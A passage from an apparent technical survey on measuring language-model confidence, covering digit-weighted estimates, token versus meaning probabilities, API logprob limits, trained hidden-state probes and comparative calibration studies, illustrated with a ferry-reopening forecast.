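If the model wrote 80, the same formula would give 87 + 0 = 87. So the estimate still depends partly on the draw, which the method was meant to avoid. At a temperature of 1, the errors cancel out over many runs, since 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 87 is again 90.5. If the software always takes the most likely digit, the answer is 92 every time. An exact calculation requires running the model once for each possible tens digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider the shortcut reasonable because the tens digit matters most, and the error can't exceed nine points.

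Numbers without exactly two digits can cause much larger errors. The formula always treats the first digit as the tens digit, so it turns "100" into 10 and "5" into 50. Suppose a model writes "95" with probability 0.8 and "100" with probability 0.2. The true average is 96, but a researcher who saw the reply "95" and applied the formula would calculate 79. Asking for a two-digit number from 00 to 99 prevents this.

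### Readings taken after reasoning

So far, the model has answered straight away, but on hard questions people usually want it to reason first, which changes what the token probabilities measure. In the forum thread *Best way to make GPT estimate probabilities?*, a user interested in forecasting tournaments asked whether the token probabilities still mean the same thing if the model reasons before producing a single-token answer.

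Every token probability depends on all the text before it, so when a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer mostly shows that the answer agrees with the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "repairs are ahead of schedule, so the line should reopen in time", then "Yes" is almost the only sensible next word and may get a probability of 0.99. The reasoning might have reached the opposite conclusion in another run, and the 0.99 does not reflect that possibility.

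To get the probability of "Yes" given only the question, the researcher has to average over the chains of reasoning that the model might write:

P("Yes" | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P("Yes" | question, chain)

Suppose ten runs produce seven chains that end with a probability of 0.99 for "Yes" and three that end with 0.01. The average is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.696, although no chain gives a probability near 0.7.

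Counting the final answers would have given 0.70, so the token probabilities add almost nothing here. They don't remove the sampling noise either. With ten chains, the standard error of the average is about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 4.5 points takes about 100 chains.

Candidate percentages have the same problem. Once the reasoning contains "so I would put this at about 70%", the token "70" gets nearly all the probability, and the expected number is close to 70 even if other chains of reasoning would have led to different numbers. If the researcher reads the probabilities before any reasoning, one run is enough, but the estimate then misses anything the reasoning would have added.

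### The probability of a string and the probability of a claim

These methods all start from the probability of some text, and people disagree about whether that can be evidence about the ferry. Wagner and Abend, who introduced the coin example, give several reasons for doubt. One is that people don't write about things in proportion to how often they occur. They cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow.

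The coin argument can also be applied to text by writers who have to predict an outcome they haven't seen. The probability of the word "Yes" will match the chance of the event if the writers estimate that chance correctly and answer "Yes" at random with that probability. But people who want to be right always give the answer they think is more likely.

This argument also applies to P(True). Someone who has to mark an answer as true or false, and wants to be right as often as possible, will mark it true whenever its chance of being true is above 50%. The argument applies less well to candidate percentages, since the token "70" names a probability. Averaging over "60", "70" and "80" combines several reports the model might have made, and Wagner and Abend recommend explicit reports.

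Researchers can deal with different wordings by adding up the probabilities of all strings that mean the same thing. Wagner and Abend accept this for simple cases such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", but ask which group a string like "probably heads" should belong to.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats the probability of a phrase as a measurement from which a researcher can estimate the probability of a state of the world, while agreeing that the two aren't the same. In one example, a model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt without adding information changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the two phrases mean the same thing, and their total probability is 0.60 both times.

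Before the test, the researcher assigns each phrase to a state, or to a separate category if it fits none. They then use cases with a known reference probability to fit a curve that converts the grouped totals into state probabilities. In the example, this lowers the probability that the case is urgent from 0.60 to 0.51.

Dixon tested the method on two language models, using market reports compiled from Federal Reserve data and simulations in which the correct probabilities were known exactly. The estimates from phrase probabilities were better than the numbers the same models wrote out, and they changed little when Dixon paraphrased the prompt, though the order of the evidence still affected them. The method needs a fixed list of states and suitable cases to fit the curve. For a single question about a ferry, a forecaster would have to use a curve fitted to other questions, which might not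 suit this one.

Dixon therefore agrees with Wagner and Abend that the raw 79% can't be assumed to be the chance of reopening. They disagree about whether the token probabilities are still worth using. Dixon's results suggest they can be, at least where a researcher can check the correction on new cases.

### When pretrained models are calibrated by meaning

Dixon fits the link between text and states from outside the model. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ask when calibration should appear without any such correction. They also add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning:

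P(meaning k | question) = Σ p(answer | question), over all answers that mean k

There are too many possible answers to list, so the researchers sampled 50 per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them, usually with a second language model. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence that its most common answer is right.

Their explanation starts from the loss that pretraining minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. A small adjustment would help: whenever the confidence is 70%, scale down every answer with the leading meaning until they total 60%, and scale up the rest to match. The average loss before and after is

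before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696
after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

(These figures omit the part of the loss that depends on the wording, which stays the same.) Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work only partly supports this assumption.

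Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict before it starts to write. It produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of its first token. To do that, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering Paris, however it words the answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration where a pretrained model can estimate the distribution of its answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify which answer is right.

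Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on trivia and maths questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered straight away were almost always well calibrated, including the small ones. Calibration was similar whether they answered in a word or a full sentence, which suggests that adding up probabilities by meaning handles different wordings well when answers are short facts. The theory does not predict good calibration after reinforcement learning, and many models trained that way were overconfident.

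It also explains why reasoning makes calibration worse. On a hard maths problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer before working it out. Pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident on both maths datasets. On the school-level problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, although well under 100% of the chains of reasoning reached it. The ferry's 0.696 would be too low if the same pattern held, but the tests used questions with known answers, and forecasts may behave differently.

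In a more direct test, the researchers trained small additions to five pretrained Qwen2.5 models so that each model could predict the distribution of its own answers from a school maths question alone. Answers were better calibrated for the models and answer styles where this was easier. Since the training doesn't require correct answers, a developer could use it as an early warning of poor calibration on questions that nobody has solved.

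The theory doesn't fully answer Wagner and Abend, because it defines calibration against the answers in the data. If 90% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular mistake, a model that fits those texts perfectly gives the mistake a probability of 90%. On trivia, the most common answer is usually true, so calibration against the data rarely looks different from calibration against the truth. The training text contains no answer about the ferry, so the model has to rely on how people write about similar cases.

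### Which interfaces return the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read the logit of every token and can follow every possible first digit to calculate an exact expected number. Commercial interfaces return much less. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, describes an option to return the logprob of each output token and a list of likely alternatives. The maximum number of alternatives per position is 20 according to AI SDK, a third-party software library, and five according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023).

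The option isn't available for every model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't get token probabilities from the two strongest models in the guide. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, which may have different rules.

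Even where the option exists, it may not return the alternative tokens. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 models returned the logprob of each token they had written but an empty list of alternatives. That is enough to score the answer's own tokens but not to do the ferry calculation, which also needs the probability of "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.55 and the probability of "No" is unknown, the result could be anything from 55% to 100%.

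Google offers logprobs for Gemini models through its Vertex AI service. The range is 1 to 20 candidates per position, according to the reference pages of the software library LangChain. A developer moving to Google's newer Interactions interface reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that it lacked the logprobs settings. Merdjanovska and colleagues list the interfaces for Claude, Amazon's Bedrock service and OpenAI among those that return no logprobs, but some OpenAI models do return them, according to OpenAI's documentation.

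A limit of 20 alternatives has little effect on an expected number if the model puts most of its probability on a few round values. The error is at most 100 points times the missing probability, so if the list covers 97% of the distribution, the rest can shift the average by no more than three points.

If an interface returns no probabilities, the researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. With 100 one-word replies, an estimate of 79% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

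## Training an output layer on hidden states

Researchers who can read a model's hidden states can get probabilities from them instead of from the model's words or token probabilities. They record the hidden states for many questions with known answers, then fit a small layer that turns each state into a probability. This layer is called a trained head, or a probe if the rest of the model stays unchanged. In the ferry example, the layer gave 62%.

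### A logistic head

The simplest head uses the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling, but its input is a whole hidden state instead of a single score:

p = σ(w·h + b), where w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. In Llama 2 7B a hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the head has 4,097 parameters, compared with about 7 billion in the model. For example, if a hidden state had only three entries, 1.2, −0.5 and 2.0, with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and b = −0.1, the score would be 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62.

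Fitting the weights takes labelled examples. For the ferry, each example could be a past question about a closed transport line, labelled 1 if the line reopened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. If the head judges the model's answers, someone has to mark those answers right or wrong. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) has the model answer each question and labels the question by whether the model's answer matches the known answer. *LUMOS* (2026) instead pairs every question with one correct and one incorrect answer.

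Training minimises the average logarithmic loss, which machine-learning papers call cross-entropy. The software starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps. For one example with label y, a step of size η is

w ← w + η(y − p)h
b ← b + η(y − p)

Suppose the head gave a probability of 0.62. If the line reopened, y − p is 0.38 and the step moves w towards h, so the head will give similar hidden states a higher probability. If the line stayed shut, y − p is −0.62 and the step moves w away from h, by a larger amount because the error was larger.

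### Choosing the token and the layer

Researchers often read the hidden state of the last token, because it can draw on all the text before it. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared reading it before the model answered, at the end of a prompt asking how likely it was to succeed, with reading it afterwards, at the end of a prompt asking how likely the answer was to be right. Across five open-weight models, reading after the answer gave a lower calibration error at most of each model's layers, but it requires a complete answer. Kale recovered much of the improvement without a complete answer by training a second output layer on the state before the answer to predict the output of the one that reads the state afterwards.

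Researchers usually choose the layer by fitting a separate head at each candidate layer and comparing the heads on held-out validation data. *LUMOS* keeps the layer with the highest AUROC, and Kale keeps the one with the lowest ECE. These criteria can lead to different choices because AUROC doesn't measure calibration. In Kale's tests, calibration was usually best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers.

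In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) fitted heads to a forecasting model at 36 layers and seven points in its reasoning, with three ways of combining tokens, 756 combinations in all. They justify their choice with scores on the same 302 test questions that they use for their main result. The winner of such a large comparison tends to look better than it is, so the main result is probably a little optimistic. For two other models, they chose the head on separate validation data.

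### Combining many tokens

The last token's state may have lost information that earlier states contained. A head can use those states too if the researcher first combines, or pools, them into one input. In these formulas, h₁ to h_N are the states of N tokens at one layer:

| Pooling | Input to the head | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | h_N | Whatever the model has carried forward to the end of the text |
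| Mean | (1/N) Σ h_j | The average level of each feature over the text |
| Attention | Σ a_j h_j, where a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ exp(q·h_i) | The states of the tokens most relevant to the label |
| Covariance | (1/N) Σ (Lᵀh_j)(Rᵀh_j)ᵀ | Which features tend to be high or low together |

Mean pooling is easy to inspect because the head is linear up to the final sigmoid, so the average state's score before the sigmoid equals the average of the tokens' scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to colour each word by its score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also tests taking the highest score of any token, which can detect a single revealing word in a long text, though a misleading word can also raise the score.

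Attention pooling learns a query vector q along with the head's weights. If q·h is 2 for one token and 0 for another, softmax gives them 88% and 12% of the weight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses several queries and adds up their scores, so that each query can weight the tokens differently. The extra flexibility makes fitting harder, because the head must learn how to weight the tokens as well as how to score them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared attention with the mean in probes that detect harmful text. Attention did about as well on a model's ordinary hidden states, but consistently worse on states converted into a form that several models could share.

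Covariance pooling can detect patterns that averages miss. Suppose two features have the values (1, 1) at the first token of a text and (−1, −1) at the second, while in another text they have the values (1, −1) and then (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), but the average product of the features is 1 in the first text and −1 in the second. The trained matrices L and R reduce each state to k numbers, and the head gives a weight to each of the k × k average products. These aren't strictly covariances, since the formula doesn't subtract the means. Sarfati and colleagues used k = 64 and found this method better calibrated on forecasts than attention.

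### Why calibration holds only on similar data

Once training has reached the lowest possible loss, the steps for all the training cases cancel out:

Σ (y − p) = 0 and Σ (y − p)h = 0

The first equation means that the average forecast equals the actual frequency. Together, the two equations mean that the errors are uncorrelated with every entry of the hidden state and with the score. Platt scaling can't improve a fully fitted head on its training data, because rescaling and shifting the score gives another head of the same form, and training has already found the best one. The head's forecasts can still be too high or too low at particular scores if the true relationship doesn't follow a logistic curve.

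A head can also fit its training cases well but predict new ones poorly. With 4,097 parameters and 1,000 cases, it can nearly always separate the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Training would then push every forecast towards 0 or 1. To prevent this, Kale compresses the hidden states to fewer dimensions before fitting. Sarfati and colleagues keep the version of the head with the lowest loss on held-out questions. With such precautions, a head should be roughly calibrated on new cases from the same source.

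New cases may have a different base rate from the training data. Suppose half of the lines in the training data reopened on time but only a quarter of lines like this ferry do, and that the hidden states of lines that do and don't reopen on time look the same as before. The odds of reopening on time are then a third of those in the training data, so the score should fall by ln 3, from 0.5 to −0.6, and the probability from 62% to 35%. *LUMOS* has this problem because its examples were chosen so that exactly half are correct. Anyone who knows the new base rate can fix the error by changing b.

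The problem is harder when hidden states relate to the label differently in new data than in the training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes on question answering and summarisation and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. Their score measures how well a probe picks out bad answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small network using a middle layer's hidden states scored 0.63 when trained on the dataset it was tested on, 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on one dataset from a different task. On long answers, the same change of task reduced the score from 0.32 to 0.04.

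The probability of the answer's own tokens, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on the short answers. Almost no probe beat it there once the data had changed. But linear probes still did well when the researchers refitted them to the new data, so the information was still in the hidden states and the old weights no longer extracted it. Recalibration couldn't have repaired those probes, because they ranked the cases in the wrong order. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) found a similar loss, with the AUROC of hidden-state probes falling by 0.299 outside the domain they were fitted on.

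Stacey and colleagues also found that reading a middle layer and averaging over tokens made probes more robust. These choices often made little difference on familiar data, so a researcher who tests only on such data could easily choose a fragile probe.

### What the head is trained to predict

The labels determine what the head's number means. Suppose a model answered "Yes" in 14 of 20 runs on a past question about a closed line. Depending on the purpose of the head, the researcher could use any of these targets:

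| Target | Line reopened | Line stayed shut |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 1 | 0 |
| The model's success rate | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The share of the model's answers that say "Yes" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An output layer trained on outcomes estimates the probability that a line reopens. One trained on success rates estimates how often the model answers such questions correctly. One trained on the model's own answers predicts the model's answer, regardless of whether the line reopens.

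In an early example from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a head to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the last token of a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked each one. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled 1 and 10 labelled 0. Each label records the outcome of one attempt, but the head's only input is the question, so it has to give all 30 copies the same number. The loss is lowest when that number is 20/30, the model's success rate on that question.

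A head that reads the state after a particular answer has a different ideal output. That answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect head would output 1 or 0. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction precise in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. If a model's success rate on a question is μ, a head that outputs exactly μ still has an expected Brier score of μ(1 − μ) against single answers, as derived earlier. For a success rate of 2/3, that is 0.22.

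The success rate μ is more useful than the correctness of a single answer for deciding whether to let a model try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Yang and colleagues used linear probes to predict this chance for Qwen3-8B on maths problems. With 16 attempts, the mean squared error was 0.027. Predictions based on knowing whether one sampled answer was right had an error of 0.125, because a correct answer could come from a model that always succeeds or from one that succeeds half the time.

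A high success rate can come from guessing rather than knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by guessing at random.

The P(IK) head on their largest model was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The researchers then tested it on other tasks and compared it with a head trained on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, guessing the last word of a passage, and writing Python functions. Neither head had trained on maths word problems. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the Brier score:

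| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia head ranked the questions very well but its probabilities were poor, which recalibration can mostly fix. On the passages, it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. Training on more tasks improved both scores on the word problems but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

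The head responded sensibly to new information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. This happened even though the head's training had included no prompts with articles.

### Predicting the model's own answers

Training an output layer to predict the distribution of the model's own answers doesn't require anyone to mark those answers as right or wrong. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested this on series of numbers in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They gave Llama 2 7B each series as text, sampled 100 continuations for the next number, and trained a probe to predict the results from the model's hidden states before it had written anything. The probe's input was the hidden states of the series'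 last token at the last eight layers, 32,768 values in total.

The numbers ranged from thousandths to thousands, and with an ordinary squared error the largest ones would have dominated training. Piskorz and colleagues therefore split each number into a magnitude and a value, so that 347 becomes 3.47 × 10². One small network gives a probability p_k for each power of ten, and another gives a value r_k to go with it. The prediction is the weighted average

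ŷ = Σ p_k × r_k × 10^k

over the three most likely powers. Suppose the probe gives 10¹ a probability of 0.1 with a value of 9.5, and 10² a probability of 0.9 with a value of 1.1. The prediction is then 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 110 = 108.5. On series between −1 and 1, this design cut the squared error by 33% to 42% compared with a plain network. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the information.

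On those series, the probe predicted both the mean and the median of the model's samples with a mean squared error of 0.006. Its error was 0.015 when predicting the number the model writes if it always picks the most likely token, compared with 0.109 for repeating the last number in the series and 0.065 for using the average of the series. The probe was also nearly as good as the model at predicting the actual next number, with an error of 0.0562 compared with 0.0555 for the mean of the model's 100 samples.

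To recover the spread of the samples as well, Piskorz and colleagues predicted seven quantiles. The 95% quantile, for example, is the number that 95% of the samples fall below. For a quantile τ, a prediction q and a sample y, the quantile loss is

loss = τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

When τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 if the prediction q is one unit too low and 0.05 if it is one unit too high. Raising q slightly reduces the loss on every sample above it and increases the loss on every sample below it. These effects balance when 0.95 times the share of samples above q equals 0.05 times the share below, which happens when exactly 5% of the samples are above q.

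The 5% and 95% quantiles together form a 90% interval. On new artificial series of the kind used in training, these intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples. Real series, such as airline passenger numbers, were harder:

| Training data, tested on real series | Samples inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Series from other real datasets | 82.1% |
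| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

All of these figures compare the probe with the model's samples. If the model is overconfident, a perfect probe will reproduce its overconfidence, and the real next number will fall outside the interval more than 10% of the time.

The probe is faster than sampling. One pass through the model and probe took 0.034 seconds, while generating one sample took 1.59 seconds and generating 100 took 3.28 seconds. In the ferry example, a similar probe might estimate how often the model would conclude "Yes" without generating a hundred chains of reasoning. Piskorz and colleagues tested only numbers that the model writes without reasoning, so this use would need its own test.

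### Frozen models and jointly trained heads

Piskorz and colleagues kept the model's weights frozen, but Kadavath and colleagues trained all of them together with the P(IK) head. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* compares a probe on a frozen model with the same head trained alongside LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's weights. The frozen probe beat simpler methods on multiple-choice questions, but when the model had to write its own answers, good results required changing its weights. The probe read only the last layer, where Kale and Stacey and colleagues got worse results than in the middle layers, so the comparison may understate how well a probe on a frozen model can work.

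If a probe on a frozen model predicts which answers are right, the hidden states must already have contained that information in some form. If the model and the output layer are trained together, the model may have learned to represent that information only because of the training. Joint training can also change the model's other outputs. To limit this, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, which also cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 29.9% to 10.8%.

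The probabilities from a frozen probe can also serve as targets for training a model to state its confidence. *Activated LoRA* (2025) first trains a probe on answers marked right or wrong, rounds its probabilities to 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and then trains an adapter to output the rounded values. A "75%" in such a model's reply is therefore the adapter's prediction of the probe's rounded probability.

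### What a person can learn from the number

The weights w of a logistic head define a single direction in the space of hidden states, and the head's probability depends only on how far a state lies along that direction. Researchers can look at which texts lie far along it and which words put them there. They can also push hidden states along it to see whether the model's answers change, an experiment known as steering. A written probability such as "70%" doesn't provide a direction to study in these ways.

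The direction an output layer learns depends on the dataset as well as the model. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* defines a separate "uncertainty direction" for each dataset. The output layer may also rely on features that have little to do with the model's knowledge, such as words that tend to appear in hard questions.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model can answer or just how hard the question is. They trained heads on two models of the same size, A and B, that had learned from different text, and compared P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of the models got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477, respectively. Each head gave a higher average on the questions its own model got right, so P(IK) partly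 reflects the particular model, but the differences of about 0.06 are small.

In a second test they trained both models to predict A's successes, and both reached an AUROC of 0.863. Model B had some advantage in predicting its own successes (0.872 compared with 0.846). *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* likewise found that models can learn to predict whether other models' answers are right. An outside observer could therefore also estimate much of what such a head measures.

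The head outputs 62% without any reasons, such as repair schedules or the history of closed ferry lines, and even a complete list of its 4,096 weights wouldn't supply them. The number also depends on labels that were never given to the model. Refitting the head to a set of lines that reopened more often would raise the 62%, even with the same model and prompt. The method of marking answers matters too, and Stacey and colleagues found that, for long answers, it strongly affected how well probes worked on new data. The 62% is therefore best understood as a statistical estimate based on the model's internal state, not as the model's own opinion about the ferry.

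### Costs

Running a trained output layer takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's hidden states. The commercial interfaces described earlier return text and at most some token probabilities, so in practice researchers need to use an open-weight model or work at the company that owns the model.

Collecting the labels can take much more work than fitting the layer. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* reports that adapters needed about 1,000 labelled answers to beat its baselines. Sarfati and colleagues used 11,835 forecasts on 3,945 questions for each of two models. Forecasts can be labelled only after the events, and old events are unsuitable if the model's training text already revealed the outcome. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, avoid labelling by training a head on ordinary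 text. The head scores every word in the vocabulary separately, so several good words can all score highly, but the scores measure the quality of wording more directly than the chance of an event.

Each new model needs a new output layer, because the entries of its hidden states have different meanings and may differ in number. Records of outcomes, such as which lines reopened, can be reused, but success rates and samples of the old model's answers can't, because they describe that model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tries to avoid refitting by describing each hidden state by its angles to the hidden states of 600 reference examples. Two models that process the same examples then share a set of coordinates, so a probe fitted to one can be tried on the other.

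## Comparisons on the same questions

Researchers compare these kinds of numbers by computing several for the same questions and scoring them against the known answers. The best kind has varied from study to study. The studies differ in how they obtain the numbers, which replies they count, and whether a method could learn from labelled examples.

### Early studies with different winners

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports an influential result in favour of stated numbers. The researchers tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On trivia, ChatGPT's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for what the researchers call the model's conditional probabilities. On the science questions the difference was small (0.234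 against 0.256), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut the ECE of the top guess to 0.065.

The researchers estimated the conditional probabilities in this study by sampling, because most of the models' interfaces returned no token probabilities. They drew ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer. The study therefore compares stated numbers with sampling agreement. It also scores each method on the answer it produced, so the methods' probabilities didn't always refer to the same answer.

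Much of the advantage of stated numbers was in calibration, which a fitted temperature can improve. After Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to every method, stated numbers had a slightly better Brier score than sampling agreement on trivia for ChatGPT (0.138 against 0.142). Sampling agreement was better for GPT-4 (0.077 against 0.084) and clearly better for Claude 1 (0.117 against 0.160). Stated numbers still did better on TruthfulQA for all five models. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten samples, so agreement is a poor guide there.

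A year later, *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) reported instead that trained probes were the most reliable of five methods compared on eight open-weight models. Stated confidence and sampling agreement were workable alternatives for instruction-tuned models. One test used facts from Wikipedia, half of them made false by a random swap, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China". The other tested how well the methods predicted whether a model would answer a factual question correctly.

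The probes had a large advantage. Mahaut and colleagues trained the probes for the first test on about 54,000 labelled statements from the same collection as the test statements, while the other methods used no labels. The researchers scored every method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the cases, so their result is about ranking and doesn't directly conflict with a result about calibration.

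Both studies used questions with one right answer. In the census questions of Cruz and colleagues, the facts given don't settle the outcome. On these questions, instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities for multiple-choice answers and improved that of stated numbers. The token probabilities showed too much uncertainty in base models and too little in tuned ones. Which method is better calibrated can therefore depend on whether the model has been instruction-tuned, and Tian and colleagues compared the methods only on tuned models.

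Other early comparisons also disagree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one that favours token probabilities on less common questions and another that favours sampling agreement over stated numbers. The paper shows that the better signal can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same.

### When a model uses only a few numbers

When asked to state its confidence, a model may use only a few different values, a practical weakness that calibration scores don't reveal. Qwen3-32B used only eight on 872 film reviews. Merdjanovska and colleagues also had it classify a second set of reviews, shopping results and the topics of questions, and it used at most 12 values on each of the four datasets.

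A user might want to accept a model's confident answers and send the rest to a person. On the film reviews, rejecting the 23.6% of answers with the lowest stated confidence leaves answers that are 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejects 39.7%, so a user who wants at least 98% accuracy has to reject that many. With the digit-weighted number, which averages over the digits the model might have written, the user has to reject only 28.1% to reach 98%.

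To compare the methods over all thresholds, Merdjanovska and colleagues plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected and take the area under this curve, called AUARC. Higher is better. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Score | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cases with one of the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 92% |
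| Token probability of the chosen label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0% |
| Digit-weighted number | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1% |

Weighting by digits removed nearly all the ties and improved both measures of ranking, but the ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. This makes sense because the method spreads repeated answers of 95 over nearby values such as 93.8 and 95.6. If the model is overconfident at 95%, it is about equally overconfident at those values, and correcting that takes labelled data.

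The ECE column is a weak guide in any case. The study's baseline of random confidence values has an ECE of 0.223, lower than all three methods. (Random values spread evenly from 0 to 1 should score about 0.25 at best with ten bins, so the published ECE figures call for some caution.)

A method can also perform better while still producing many ties. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for the two most likely labels with a confidence for each, the top label's confidence had an AUROC of 0.689 and an ECE of 0.202, both better than for the digit-weighted number, even though 93% of the values were among the five most common. This method needs no token probabilities, but it uses 2.3 times the tokens of a plain answer, compared with 1.7 times for the digit-weighted number.

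Ties can also distort the evaluation. A method with few distinct values gives only a few real points on the accuracy-rejection curve, and researchers often join these points with straight lines. Suppose a method gives every answer the same confidence and 65% of the answers are right. The user can then reject either nothing or everything. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the user rejects everything, so the area under the straight line is (0.65 + 1)/2 = 0.825. This is higher than the area for any of the five methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested with Qwen3-32B, although identical confidences give no information about which answers are right.

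They recommend steps instead, which hold the accuracy at its current value until the next threshold a user could actually choose. The useless method then gets 0.65. With this change, agreement among four sampled labels also fell from first place (0.808) to last (0.683). AUROC avoids the problem by counting each tie as half.

Letting the model reason before answering hurt the token probabilities most. Their AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance, while the stated number's AUROC barely changed (0.661 and 0.659). This fits the earlier point that, after reasoning, an answer's probability mostly reflects how well the answer agrees with the reasoning.

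Models differ in how much of the probability range they use. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected stated probabilities from 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were about details that only someone who was there would know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of probabilities and had a Brier score of 0.103. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it scored 0.367. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

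The benchmark counts a reply without a usable answer as a random guess with 25% confidence. The average penalty for refusing is therefore 0.1875, compared with 0.81 for a wrong answer given with 90% confidence. Most refusals were on questions about the exact words of well-known texts, and many of these were due to copyright, so a model's score can partly reflect its copyright policy.

### An audit of stated, sampled and probed confidence

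Ghosh and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and pass marks before running their main tests, which made it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics.

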